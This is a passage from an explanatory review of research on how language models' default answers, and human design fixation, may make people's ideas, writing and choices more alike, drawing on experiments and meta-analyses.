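| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Karouzos and colleagues connect the difference to the fine-tuning data. Think's examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned version of Think and typically recovered about 40% of the variety that Think had lost. Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the first two stages, kept 93% of the base model's variety, so reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model.

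Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because base models make more mistakes and wrong answers can differ in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. For stories, which have no correct answer, both versions lost 63% of the base model's variety, though a model acting as judge chose their stories more than 97% of the time.

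The effect of reasoning also depends on which way variety is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning first, its answers became less accurate but hardly more varied. Parikh turned reasoning off in 25 census models that have a setting for it, and 22 of them gave less common answers. Average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits with the models' usual settings to 2.10 with reasoning off. The results are compatible, because a model can switch from the common answer to one that other models rarely give, and then repeat that just as often. Parikh's result suggests that some of the agreement between models arises during reasoning, and not only in training.

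If the fine-tuning data matter as much as Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest, better data should be able to increase variety. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small chat models, using people's answers to three large social surveys. They measured how likely two separate answers to the same question are to match. Three models began with a typical match rate 1.6 to 2.9 times that of the survey respondents. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four models came close to the human rate in all three surveys.

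## How can an example narrow what a person thinks of?

An example can narrow a person's thinking because people tend to build new ideas from what is already in their minds. Psychologists showed this well before chatbots existed, using examples that experimenters supplied and examples that people recalled themselves. A model's default therefore matters to the extent that it narrows thinking more than the user's own first idea would have.

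### Animals from another planet

In *Structured Imagination* (1994), the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals that might live on another planet. Most of the animals were symmetrical and had familiar sense organs and limbs, even when Ward told people to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether the animal was believable.

According to *Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (1997), people who tried to make their animals as different as possible from Earth's were just as likely to keep the symmetry, senses and limbs, though they varied the number of organs and limbs more. Another group described things that might live on another planet, at first without being limited to animals or asked for drawings. They used the standard features less often, but 75% still gave their creatures standard senses. The word "animal" may therefore have caused part of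 the narrowing. A request to a model usually names a concept too, so it may bring typical cases to the user's mind before the model answers.

Ward also found that people who started from a particular Earth animal invented less. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) point out that this does not show that the starting point was the cause, because less creative people may both start from a known animal and invent less. To test an example's effect, researchers have to show it to some people and not to others.

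### Copying an example

In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design things such as a disposable spill-proof cup and a measuring cup for blind people, and showed some of them an example first. Those who had seen an example used its features more often than those who had not, even when a feature was unsuitable or the instructions ruled it out. They also tended to leave out what the example left out. The sample measuring cup had no overflow device, and neither did many of their designs. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. A language model's wedding plan that never mentions rain could similarly lead the user to overlook it.

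The designers may have copied because they found it hard to think of another solution. Smith and colleagues therefore chose a task with no problem to solve. They gave 94 students 20 minutes to draw as many new animals for an Earth-like planet as they could. About half of the students first spent 90 seconds looking at three examples, all of which had four legs, two antennae and a tail. Both groups drew about three animals each. Of the animals drawn by students who had seen the examples, 37% had tails and 17% had antennae, compared with 15% and 5% of those drawn by the other students. Four legs were also more common, at 19% against 14%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The students also designed toys, with similar results.

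In a second experiment, some students started drawing 23 minutes after they saw the examples. The three features then appeared 26% of the time on average, compared with 10% for students without examples. With no delay, the figures were 42% and 19%. The delay did not reliably reduce the effect of the examples, but the two comparison groups together had only 25 students.

The students may simply have thought that the researchers wanted animals like the examples. To check this, Smith and colleagues divided another 80 students into four equal groups and gave two of the groups extra instructions.

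| Group | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples only | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, told to be as different as possible | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, told to produce ideas like them | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

The instruction to be different did not reduce copying. The increase in copying from 25% to 33% is too small to show that the instruction made it worse, but students who received it clearly copied more than those who saw no examples. Smith and colleagues conclude that people copy unintentionally because the examples are fresh in memory.

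Another possible explanation is that students took tails to be normal for animals on this planet, because all three examples had one, and tried to be different in other ways. More specific instructions can also work better. In 2005 Evangelia Chrysikou and Robert Weisberg found that fixation disappeared when they told people to avoid the flawed features of an example.

Fixation also varies with the person and the example. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, Terry Purcell and colleagues found fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own field. In *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity*, Marsh and colleagues (1996) repeated the drawing task in three experiments. People copied features of the examples in all three, and copied more when they saw more examples. But the number of drawings, their detail and their other features gave no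 sign that the examples had limited people's creativity.

### Competition in memory

Smith and colleagues compare fixation to a memory effect called part-list cuing. People study a list of words, and when they later try to recall it, the experimenter gives some of them a few of the words as a reminder. In experiments Norman Slamecka published in 1968, people who received the reminder recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who did not.

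The usual explanation is that words compete to be recalled. In a simple version of this idea, each word has a strength, and

chance that a word comes to mind next = its strength ÷ total strength of all the words

In an invented example, a person's list of trees is oak, maple, pine and birch, each with a strength of 1. The chance of thinking of a tree other than oak next is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If seeing the word "oak" raises its strength to 3, that chance falls to 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The person keeps thinking of oak and may give up before thinking of birch.

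A model that answers "oak" could in this way make it harder for a user to think of other trees. But words that people recall on their own also compete with the rest, so a person who thinks of an oak unaided faces some of the same difficulty. The comparison is also loose, because a person thinking of kinds of wedding has no list to recall and can make up new ones.

### How many options come to mind

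Even without an example, people consider only a few of the possible options. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* gives the case of someone whose car breaks down on the way to the airport. Most people would think of calling a friend, taking a taxi or finding public transport. They would probably not think of trading the car for a ride or hijacking a passing car. The few options a person considers are called a consideration set.

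Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and found that the actions people consider by default are likely to occur and generally valuable. In the flubbing experiment, too, the amounts that came to mind were both common and good.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, tested where such options come from. They asked people to imagine they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds, then gave them 30 seconds to choose something to cook for dinner. Participants then listed every dish that had come to mind and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

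Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the middle of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. Fewer suited the restrictions, with 49% above the middle of that scale and 33% below it. So people mostly thought of food they usually like, including dishes that were a poor choice that evening, and considered the restrictions mainly when choosing among them. People wrote the lists after they had decided, so the lists depend on memory. In checks of this method, people typically reported two to four options.

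Morris and colleagues also used a simulation to show why such a small set can be sensible. A simulated person has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Weighing an option takes 1 unit and carrying out an action takes 25. K options come to mind, with better chances for those that have been good in the past, and the person weighs only these. The number of choices the person has time for is

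choices = 1,025 ÷ (K + 25)

Someone can weigh all 1,000 options and make one excellent choice, or weigh only five each time and make 34 fairly good ones. As long as past value was an imperfect guide to present value, the best number of options to weigh was between 2 and 12.

The options people think of unaided depend on what they have liked before, so they differ from person to person. A model that knows nothing about the user cannot reproduce those differences.

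### When a model supplies the options

Shoppers who ask a chatbot what to buy can skip thinking of brands themselves. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the chatbot's list a "generated set" and argue that it moves retrieval from the shopper's memory to the model. The researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for up to five brands in each of five product categories, and sent each request 40 times.

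They measured how often each brand appeared and how high it ranked. The second measure is the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = (1 ÷ n) · Σ (1 ÷ rank)

where n is the number of lists and a list without the brand adds zero. A brand that comes first in half of the lists and third in the other half scores (1 + 1/3) ÷ 2, or 0.67.

Malthouse and colleagues report that every list of cordless drill brands included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Since each list had room for only five brands, all 240 lists must have contained the same five in various orders. The researchers report a similar result for five cruise lines, but they also give a sixth, Disney, an MRR of 0.015. Disney must therefore have appeared in a few lists, so the other five can only have been in nearly every list.

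Some large brands never appeared, among them Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets. The models could name them, though. When the request described a shopper's needs, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When the request used language from the brands' own marketing, those figures rose to 81% and 89%. But a shopper who has never heard of Craftsman is unlikely to use that language.

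No shoppers took part in this study, so it doesn't show that people considered only the brands on the list, or that they would have thought of a wider range themselves. Malthouse and colleagues cite older experiments in which shopping software reduced the number of products people considered and drew their attention to the top of the list. The study also tested the models without web search, which could change the brands a chatbot recommends.

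### Fixation with AI tools

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi et al., 2024) tested for fixation directly in an experiment with 60 people. Participants who used an image generator while sketching ideas stayed closer to an example they had seen at the start than those who worked without the generator. They also produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality. Because the researchers supplied the example, the result does not show that people fixated on the generator's images. The tool seems to have made it harder for them to move away from the first example.

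In a more recent experiment, described in *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and then refine their ideas. Some worked alone. The others used a language model that, depending on the group, rewrote the idea, suggested improvements, asked questions about it or behaved as it normally would. Car industry experts rated the ideas, and the researchers used embeddings to measure how much the ideas differed from one another.

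The model that rewrote ideas improved them considerably, but it also made them more alike and left people feeling that the ideas were less their own. The model that asked questions also improved the ideas, without these drawbacks, and may have increased their variety. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which 640 people thought of new products.

This fits the idea that people's thinking narrows when a model supplies content, since a question leaves people to find the answer in their own memory. But when a model rewrites everyone's ideas, some of the similarity comes from the model's wording, so the people may have thought as broadly as before. To find out, researchers would have to ask them for more ideas without the model.

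### One person's ideas and a group's

Fixation makes people's ideas more alike only if they see the same example or similar ones. If every couple in a town gets one wedding idea from a different friend, each couple may become fixated on that idea, but the town's weddings will vary as much as before.

Suppose that there are 30 equally popular kinds of wedding. Each couple sees one example and adopts it with probability u, and otherwise picks one of the 30 at random. If q is the chance that two couples saw the same example, the chance that they end up with the same kind of wedding is

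P(same) = u² · q + (1 − u²) ÷ 30

The first term covers pairs in which both couples adopt their examples. In all other pairs, at least one couple picks at random, so the two match 1 time in 30. The table uses a 40% chance that a couple adopts its example.

| Where the examples come from | q | P(same) |
|---|---|---|
| A different friend for each couple, with ideas picked at random | 3% | 3% |
| Several models that agree as often as they do about trees | 90% | 17% |
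| One source that gives everyone the same example | 100% | 19% |

Each couple is equally fixated in all three rows. Couples who consult different models gain very little if those models have the same default. The effect depends strongly on how often people adopt an example, because u is squared. If couples adopted it only 10% of the time, P(same) would be about 4% even with one example for everyone.

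Classic fixation experiments usually show everyone the same examples, so participants copy the examples and their ideas also become more alike. In Smith and colleagues' first experiment, 15% of the animals students drew without examples had a tail, compared with 37% of those drawn with examples. The chance that two students' animals would both have a tail was therefore about 2% without examples (0.15²) and 14% with them (0.37²). If each student had seen a different set of example animals, the students might have copied just as much without their drawings becoming more alike.

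### Examples that widen a search

An example can also bring to mind a good option that a person would have missed. In *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*, Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which they move cargo around a train yard and protect it from trains. During 60 practice rounds, it was never useful to push cargo in front of a train. In some later rounds, the best move was to push a less valuable piece of cargo in front of a train to stop it from hitting a more valuable one. People often missed this move, though they readily switched a train onto a track where it would hit the less valuable cargo. Once they had found the pushing move, they did better on similar rounds. This suggests that they had earlier failed to think of the move, rather than considered and rejected it. If someone had suggested it, they might not have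 had to search for it.

Examples may also improve ideas while making them less varied. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas that fell into fewer categories and more often resembled the examples, but were also more novel. Those who copied more tended to have better ideas. The benefits were greatest with a single, uncommon example. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one remote part of a problem more thoroughly instead of moving between different parts. Members of a group would still need different uncommon examples, or they might all search the same part.

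In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) propose that some examples restrict people's ideas and others stimulate them. They cite brain-imaging studies in which examples did not always lead to fixation and could make people more creative. A conceptual default is usually a familiar case, so it is more likely to restrict ideas than to stimulate them. However, what is familiar depends on the user. A couple who have only been to registry-office weddings might get new ideas from a plan with a seated dinner and speeches.

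## Do people who use AI for ideas end up with similar ideas?

People who use AI for ideas tend to end up with more similar ideas than people who work alone. The difference is small on average and depends on the task and on how people use the model. In one large experiment, people who saw many AI ideas came up with more varied ideas as a group.

### The average effect

In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who used generative AI for creative work. They converted each result into an effect size, which puts studies with different measures on one scale:

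d = (average similarity with AI − average similarity without AI) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, the chance that a random AI-assisted case is more similar to its group than a random unassisted case is

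P = Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here d ÷ √2 is 0.236, so P is 59%, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

As Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the studies date from 2022 to early 2026 and compare people who used AI with people who worked alone. Many used embeddings to measure similarity, while others had experts judge how varied the work was. A single study often supplied several results, which tend to agree because they come from the same people. De Rooij and Biskjaer therefore used a three-level model, which does not count such results as independent evidence:

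result = overall effect + deviation of the study + deviation of the result within its study + sampling error

Researchers may also leave a study unpublished when it finds no effect, which would make the pooled effect too large. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that publication bias does not explain the effect, and that the effect remains when they vary the analysis. But tests for publication bias can easily miss a moderate bias with only 19 studies, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

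The effect was strongest for idea generation, one of four types of task that De Rooij and Biskjaer distinguished. The others were divergent thinking, writing and visual art, and Dolan reports no strong evidence of differences among these three. Idea generation tasks set a particular problem, such as how to improve public transport, whereas divergent thinking tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip, have few constraints.

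Requests for a wedding plan or a business idea are more like the public transport problem than the paperclip task, so the average may understate the effect for them. The effect may be larger for problems with constraints because they have fewer good solutions, and a model can give many people the same one. However, the studies being compared may also differ in their models and in how people used them, so the type of task may not be the cause.

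De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small reduction in variety across studies that compared real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. There are few such studies, and few that test whether the similarity persists after people stop using AI.

### A larger estimate from fewer studies

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found an effect more than twice as large. It estimated that AI changes the diversity of people's ideas by g = −0.863, where g is d corrected for small samples. The estimate is negative because it measures diversity instead of similarity, so the table reverses the sign to make the two estimates comparable.

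| | de Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in similarity, in standard deviations | 0.334 | 0.863 |
| Chance that the AI-assisted case is the more similar one | 59% | 73% |
| Number of results | 61 | 6 |
| Number of studies | 19 | 4 |
| End of the literature search | early 2026 | May 2025 |

The larger estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only six results. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, or from 61% to 83% on the scale in the second row. Without one extreme result, the estimate drops to 0.656. Holzner and colleagues calculate that about 94% of the variation among the six results reflects real differences between the experiments, so the average may not describe any of them well. They had too few studies to test for publication bias.

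The choice of studies probably made the estimate larger too. One of the four studies compared stories by 59 people with stories by 60 language models, so it seems to measure how alike models are rather than how alike people become when they use one. Holzner and colleagues also left the large experiment in which AI ideas increased variety out of the six diversity results, though they included it in their analysis of creativity.

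Effect sizes can also differ when the underlying change is the same. Suppose AI raises the average similarity of two stories from 0.70 to 0.72. If the scores of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size d is 0.2. If a study first averages each person's similarity to everyone else, the scores vary less, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.04, and d becomes 0.5. Neither pooled effect therefore measures how many different ideas a group loses.

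Holzner and colleagues also found that people who used AI produced slightly more creative work, with an effect size of 0.27. The gain was larger for laypeople, at 0.65, and close to zero for participants from universities and businesses. Many people therefore have a reason to use AI, even if the group's ideas become more alike.

### What similarity between people can show

People's writing can become more similar even if their ideas haven't moved toward a model's conceptual defaults. The model may have given everyone's writing a similar style without changing their ideas, or people may drop their oddest ideas after seeing any competent example.

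To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to collect the model's own answers to the same request and check whether they are closer to the ideas of people who used the model than to the ideas of people who didn't. These answers should include some that the person did not see, because someone who follows a suggestion on the screen will produce an idea that resembles it even if the model rarely gives that suggestion.

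The meta-analyses can't settle this because they pool measures of similarity between people. Some individual experiments are more informative, but the main ones used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023 and has long since replaced. They are therefore better evidence of how people respond to suggestions than of how large the effect is with current models.

### Stories that begin with an AI idea

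Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the United Kingdom write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A computer assigned each person a topic (an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet) and a group. One group of 95 people wrote without AI, another of 100 could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and the remaining 98 people could ask for up to five.

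Each idea was a three-sentence story summary. Writers could not change the prompt or paste the idea into their own text, so any similarity came from what they chose to write after reading it. About 88% of the writers who could ask for an idea did. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI.

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity on a scale from 0 to 100 by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. The table shows how the groups with access to AI differed from the writers who worked alone.

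| | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |
| Similarity to an AI idea | +4.29 points | +4.11 points |

"Usefulness" here means how suitable a story is for its readers and how likely it is to become a published book. The gains went mostly to writers who had scored poorly on a test in which they had to list ten unrelated words. Those who had scored well wrote highly rated stories with or without AI.

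An increase of 0.87 points is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among stories by unassisted writers. This comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories. Access to five ideas did little to preserve variety across the group's stories, perhaps because GPT-4's ideas for the same topic resembled one another.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer benefits from using AI, but if they all use it, their stories become more alike.

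The last row of the table compares each story with an AI idea, which helps show where the stories converged. For writers who had asked for an idea, Doshi and Hauser measured the story's similarity to the first idea they received. For everyone else, they used a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. Stories from the group without AI scored 82.85 on average, and those from the group with one idea scored about 87.1, which is good evidence that writers built on the ideas they saw.

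This is only partial evidence that the writers moved toward GPT-4's typical story. The study does not report how similar the assisted stories were to the ideas that other writers received. If that similarity were also around 87, the writers would have moved toward what GPT-4 generally suggests for the topic. If it were around 83, each writer would have followed the particular idea they received, and a shared style might explain more of the similarity between stories. Doshi and Hauser's data should be enough to calculate it.

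### Alike as a group but not as individuals

An experiment that collects one story from each writer can't show whether AI also narrows the range of one person's ideas. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) collected many ideas from each person. They analysed data from 33 of the 36 people they recruited. Each person worked on two problems with GPT-3.5 and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt with advice such as "Turn it upside down".

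For two of the problems, participants had to suggest improvements to a toy animal and a jigsaw puzzle. For the others, they had to say what would happen if fog hid everything but people's feet, or if gravity became very weak. They had eight minutes per problem to list as many ideas as possible, preferably ones that nobody else would think of, and produced 1,271 ideas in total.

Different people's ideas were more similar when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards, but each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool. People also came up with more ideas with ChatGPT, in more categories and in more detail, though they felt less responsible for them. The wedding example follows the same pattern, with each couple considering more options while the town as a whole considers fewer.

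Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made different people's ideas more alike by giving them similar ideas, not by causing each person to fixate on one idea. The result also counts against the explanation that only style converged, because a shared style should have made each person's own ideas more alike too. However, 33 people are too few to rule out a small change within individuals, and the greater number of categories could have hidden an effect of style.

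The comparison with the cards also doesn't show how much of the difference ChatGPT caused, because no participants worked without a tool. The cards may have made ideas more varied than usual, since each person has to find their own answer to a card like "How would someone else do it?" Similarly, in Maier and colleagues' experiments, ideas lost variety when a model rewrote them but not when a model asked people questions.

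### The Build-a-Breeze Castle

The clearest case of people converging on a model's own idea comes from a toy design task. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung, who had asked people for gift ideas, toys made from everyday objects and new uses for household items. Participants used ChatGPT, used a web search or worked unaided. Each submitted one idea, and ChatGPT users' ideas received higher ratings for creativity.

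In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others, while every idea from people without it was unique. Nine people separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Nine strangers are very unlikely to have chosen this name unless ChatGPT suggested it.

Meincke and colleagues also compared the variety of ideas in five of the experiments, using embeddings and other measures. Ideas from people who used ChatGPT were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. Because the comparisons reuse the same ideas, they provide much less evidence than 45 independent tests would, but they show that the finding does not depend on one measure.

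One of the five experiments showed no clear drop. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that the researchers suggest its task was so narrow that even unaided people gave similar answers. De Rooij and Biskjaer, however, found a stronger effect in constrained tasks. Both can be true if there is little variety to lose when a task has only a few solutions, and AI narrows ideas most when a task has many possible solutions but the model strongly prefers one, as it apparently did for the brick and the fan.

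Part of the convergence may come from the participants. Knowledge at Wharton notes that they often gave ChatGPT similar prompts. That isn't surprising, since they all had the same task and no personal stake in the answer. Someone who wants a toy for a niece who loves trains would probably mention the trains, and ChatGPT might then suggest something other than a castle.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how people think after seeing an answer, because participants could submit it with little or no change. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, reproduced Lee and Chung's results from the original data. They note that ideas from ChatGPT received similar ratings whether or not people had modified them. In the experiment they examined more closely, people who spent longer on their response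 did not get higher ratings either (correlation −0.08).

If many participants mostly passed on what ChatGPT wrote, the study measures how much the model repeats itself. The nine people who submitted the same castle may have thought of other toys and decided the castle was good enough. Doshi and Hauser's experiment is better evidence about people's own ideas, because the writers had to turn each suggestion into a story themselves.

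Lee and Chung's tasks were also not meant to measure the variety of a group's ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), a newer study whose team includes all three researchers from the reanalysis, repeats this caveat. It notes that the original tasks assessed individual creativity and concerned everyday problems, not business ones. More research is therefore needed on when AI reduces the variety of a group's ideas.

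### Product ideas from models alone

Terwiesch and colleagues compared ideas from people with ideas from a model. The comparison shows how similar a model's suggestions can be before a user chooses among them, but the study did not include people working with AI.

The human ideas came from 50 students in a business course in 2021, before chatbots were common. The students had to think of physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers randomly selected 200 of their ideas and had GPT-4 produce another 200 for the same task. For half of the GPT-4 ideas, they also gave it six successful ideas from earlier courses as examples. College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and a separate group rated how novel each one was compared with products they had seen.

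| | Students | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Likelihood of purchase | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

GPT-4 generated 35 of the 40 product ideas that people most wanted to buy. To check whether it just wrote better descriptions, the researchers had an AI model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style. The ratings hardly changed, so GPT-4's advantage seems to come from the product ideas themselves.

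The weakness of GPT-4's ideas was that they were substantially more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine similarity between the embeddings of all pairs of ideas from the same source. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser, for instance, are close together in the embedding space, and both are far from a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The researchers also found less variety in AI ideas in data from three other studies, with differences that ranged from small to very large.

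People rated GPT-4's ideas only about four percentage points less novel than the students', so someone who asks for a single product idea would have trouble noticing the repetition.

Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models produce more varied ideas than GPT-4 did, but less varied ideas than people do. When the researchers increased the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas ranged almost as widely as the human ones. But it was still hard to get the models to produce some kinds of product that students had thought of.

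These results can't show whether people converge on a model's ideas, because nobody used those ideas. Users who change or reject a model's suggestions keep more of the variety in their ideas. This could be one reason the pooled effect for assisted work is small even though models often repeat themselves.

### When AI ideas add variety

The strongest contrary evidence is an experiment in which people saw AI ideas mixed with other people's. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries for creative uses for a tire, a pair of pants, a shoe, a table and a bottle. For each object, participants ranked example ideas by creativity and then submitted one idea of their own, giving 3,414 responses in all.

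The experiment varied how many examples came from GPT-3.5 (none, a few or many) and whether those examples were labeled as AI ideas. The human examples came from earlier participants under the same conditions. In the group without AI, each person saw the six most recent ideas in a chain, and their idea then replaced the oldest one for the next person. After 20 people, a new chain began with fresh examples.

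To measure variety, Ashkinaze and colleagues took the median embedding distance between the ideas in each group. They compared the groups by Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

where X is a value from a group that saw AI ideas and Y is a value from the group that did not. A delta of 0 means that neither tends to be larger, and 1 means that X is always larger. Groups that saw many AI ideas had more varied ideas than the group that saw none, with a delta of 0.31 when the AI ideas had labels and 0.26 when they did not. With only a few AI ideas, delta was 0.11 without labels, and there was no reliable increase with them. AI examples made no measurable difference to how creative the individual ideas were.

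In the group that saw only human examples, the distance between ideas fell by 0.39 with each step in the chain, on a scale where 100 is the distance between unrelated texts. In the groups that saw many AI ideas, it rose by 0.14 per step without labels and 0.18 with them. To explain this difference, Ashkinaze and colleagues propose that people who see one another's ideas gradually converge, and that ideas from outside the chain partly reset this process.

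This conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to, because the comparison groups differed. Doshi and Hauser compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw no examples. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw human examples, and in the human-only chains, each person shared five of their six examples with the next. The variety of a group's ideas depends on whether its members see the same examples, whoever wrote them, as with the couples who get wedding ideas from friends or from a model.

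Participants in the experiment saw several AI ideas at once, often mixed with human ones, and had not asked for them. This is closer to reading a web page that contains some AI text than to planning a wedding with an assistant. The participants were also unusual, since about 41% came through a newsletter for creative professionals.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how similar each person's idea was to the closest AI example on the screen, because a person is more likely to borrow from one example than from all of them. But this score tends to rise with the number of AI examples even if nobody borrows anything, since more examples give more chances of a close match. The score can help show who borrows more, but not whether the group moved toward GPT-3.5's typical ideas. If the group did move toward them, those ideas must have been different enough from the ones already in the chains to add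 variety.

According to Anderson and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2023) studied people who wrote short argumentative essays with help from either GPT-3, a base model, or InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The essays became more alike in wording and content only with InstructGPT. We would expect this if post-training strengthens a model's defaults and writers adopt them, but writers may also have accepted more of InstructGPT's suggestions because they were better.

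## Does the narrowing last and spread beyond the task?

A chatbot's wording can stay with people after a conversation ends, but the evidence that their ideas stay less varied is weak. Claims that AI is narrowing human thought often combine findings about style, ideas, choices and beliefs, although each of these can change without the others. Two couples can describe very different weddings in the same style, and someone can let an AI agent pick a film without their own taste changing.

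### Writing style

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, analysed more than 880,000 texts. In one experiment they took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release, and had three models rewrite them. They scored the complexity of each text by averaging five measures, such as the proportion of different words and the distance between grammatically linked words. Then they compared the variance of the scores before and after rewriting:

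variance = Σ(x − mean)² ÷ n

where x is a text's score and n is the number of texts. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting cut the variance by 21% to 50%. Because variance uses squared distances, this amounts to a cut of about 11% to 29% in the standard deviation, which is closer to what a reader would notice.

The paper gives separate figures for each model and kind of text for two instructions, to rephrase a text or to improve its grammar. The variance clearly fell in 10 of the 12 combinations. In one other, the fall could be due to chance, and when Llama 3 improved the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

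Sourati and colleagues also conclude that the models kept the core content. In 87% of cases, the embeddings of the original and rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95, and four of the researchers rated nearly all of 20 pairs as very similar in meaning. But embeddings can miss a change in emphasis or opinion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when instructed to correct only the grammar. Both results could be right, since a rewrite might keep the plot of a story but weaken the argument of an essay.

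Even if the models preserved the meaning perfectly, the experiment would provide little evidence about how models affect thinking. The writers had finished their texts long before a model revised them, so the model cannot have changed what they considered.

Rewriting can remove information about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to infer traits such as age, gender and personality from people's original texts, then ran the programs on the rewritten versions. For gender, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the other traits showed similar drops. Part of the drop may have occurred because the programs weren't trained on the rewritten style. Some of the links between traits and word use that the researchers describe as lost also hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use went from 0.064 to 0.055, which made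 it statistically insignificant.

### Trends since ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues also looked for a change in texts that people posted online. They followed Reddit stories and computer science abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024, and articles from the local news network Patch until November 2023. For each kind of text, they fitted the monthly variance in complexity to

variance = a + b₁ · time + b₂ · after + b₃ · time since launch

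where "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and 1 from then on. The coefficient b₁ is the trend before the launch, b₂ is any sudden change at the launch, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

| Texts | Trend before launch | Sudden change | Change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | −0.0008 | none clear | −0.0014 |
| Local news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
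| Reddit stories | none clear | none clear | −0.0021 |

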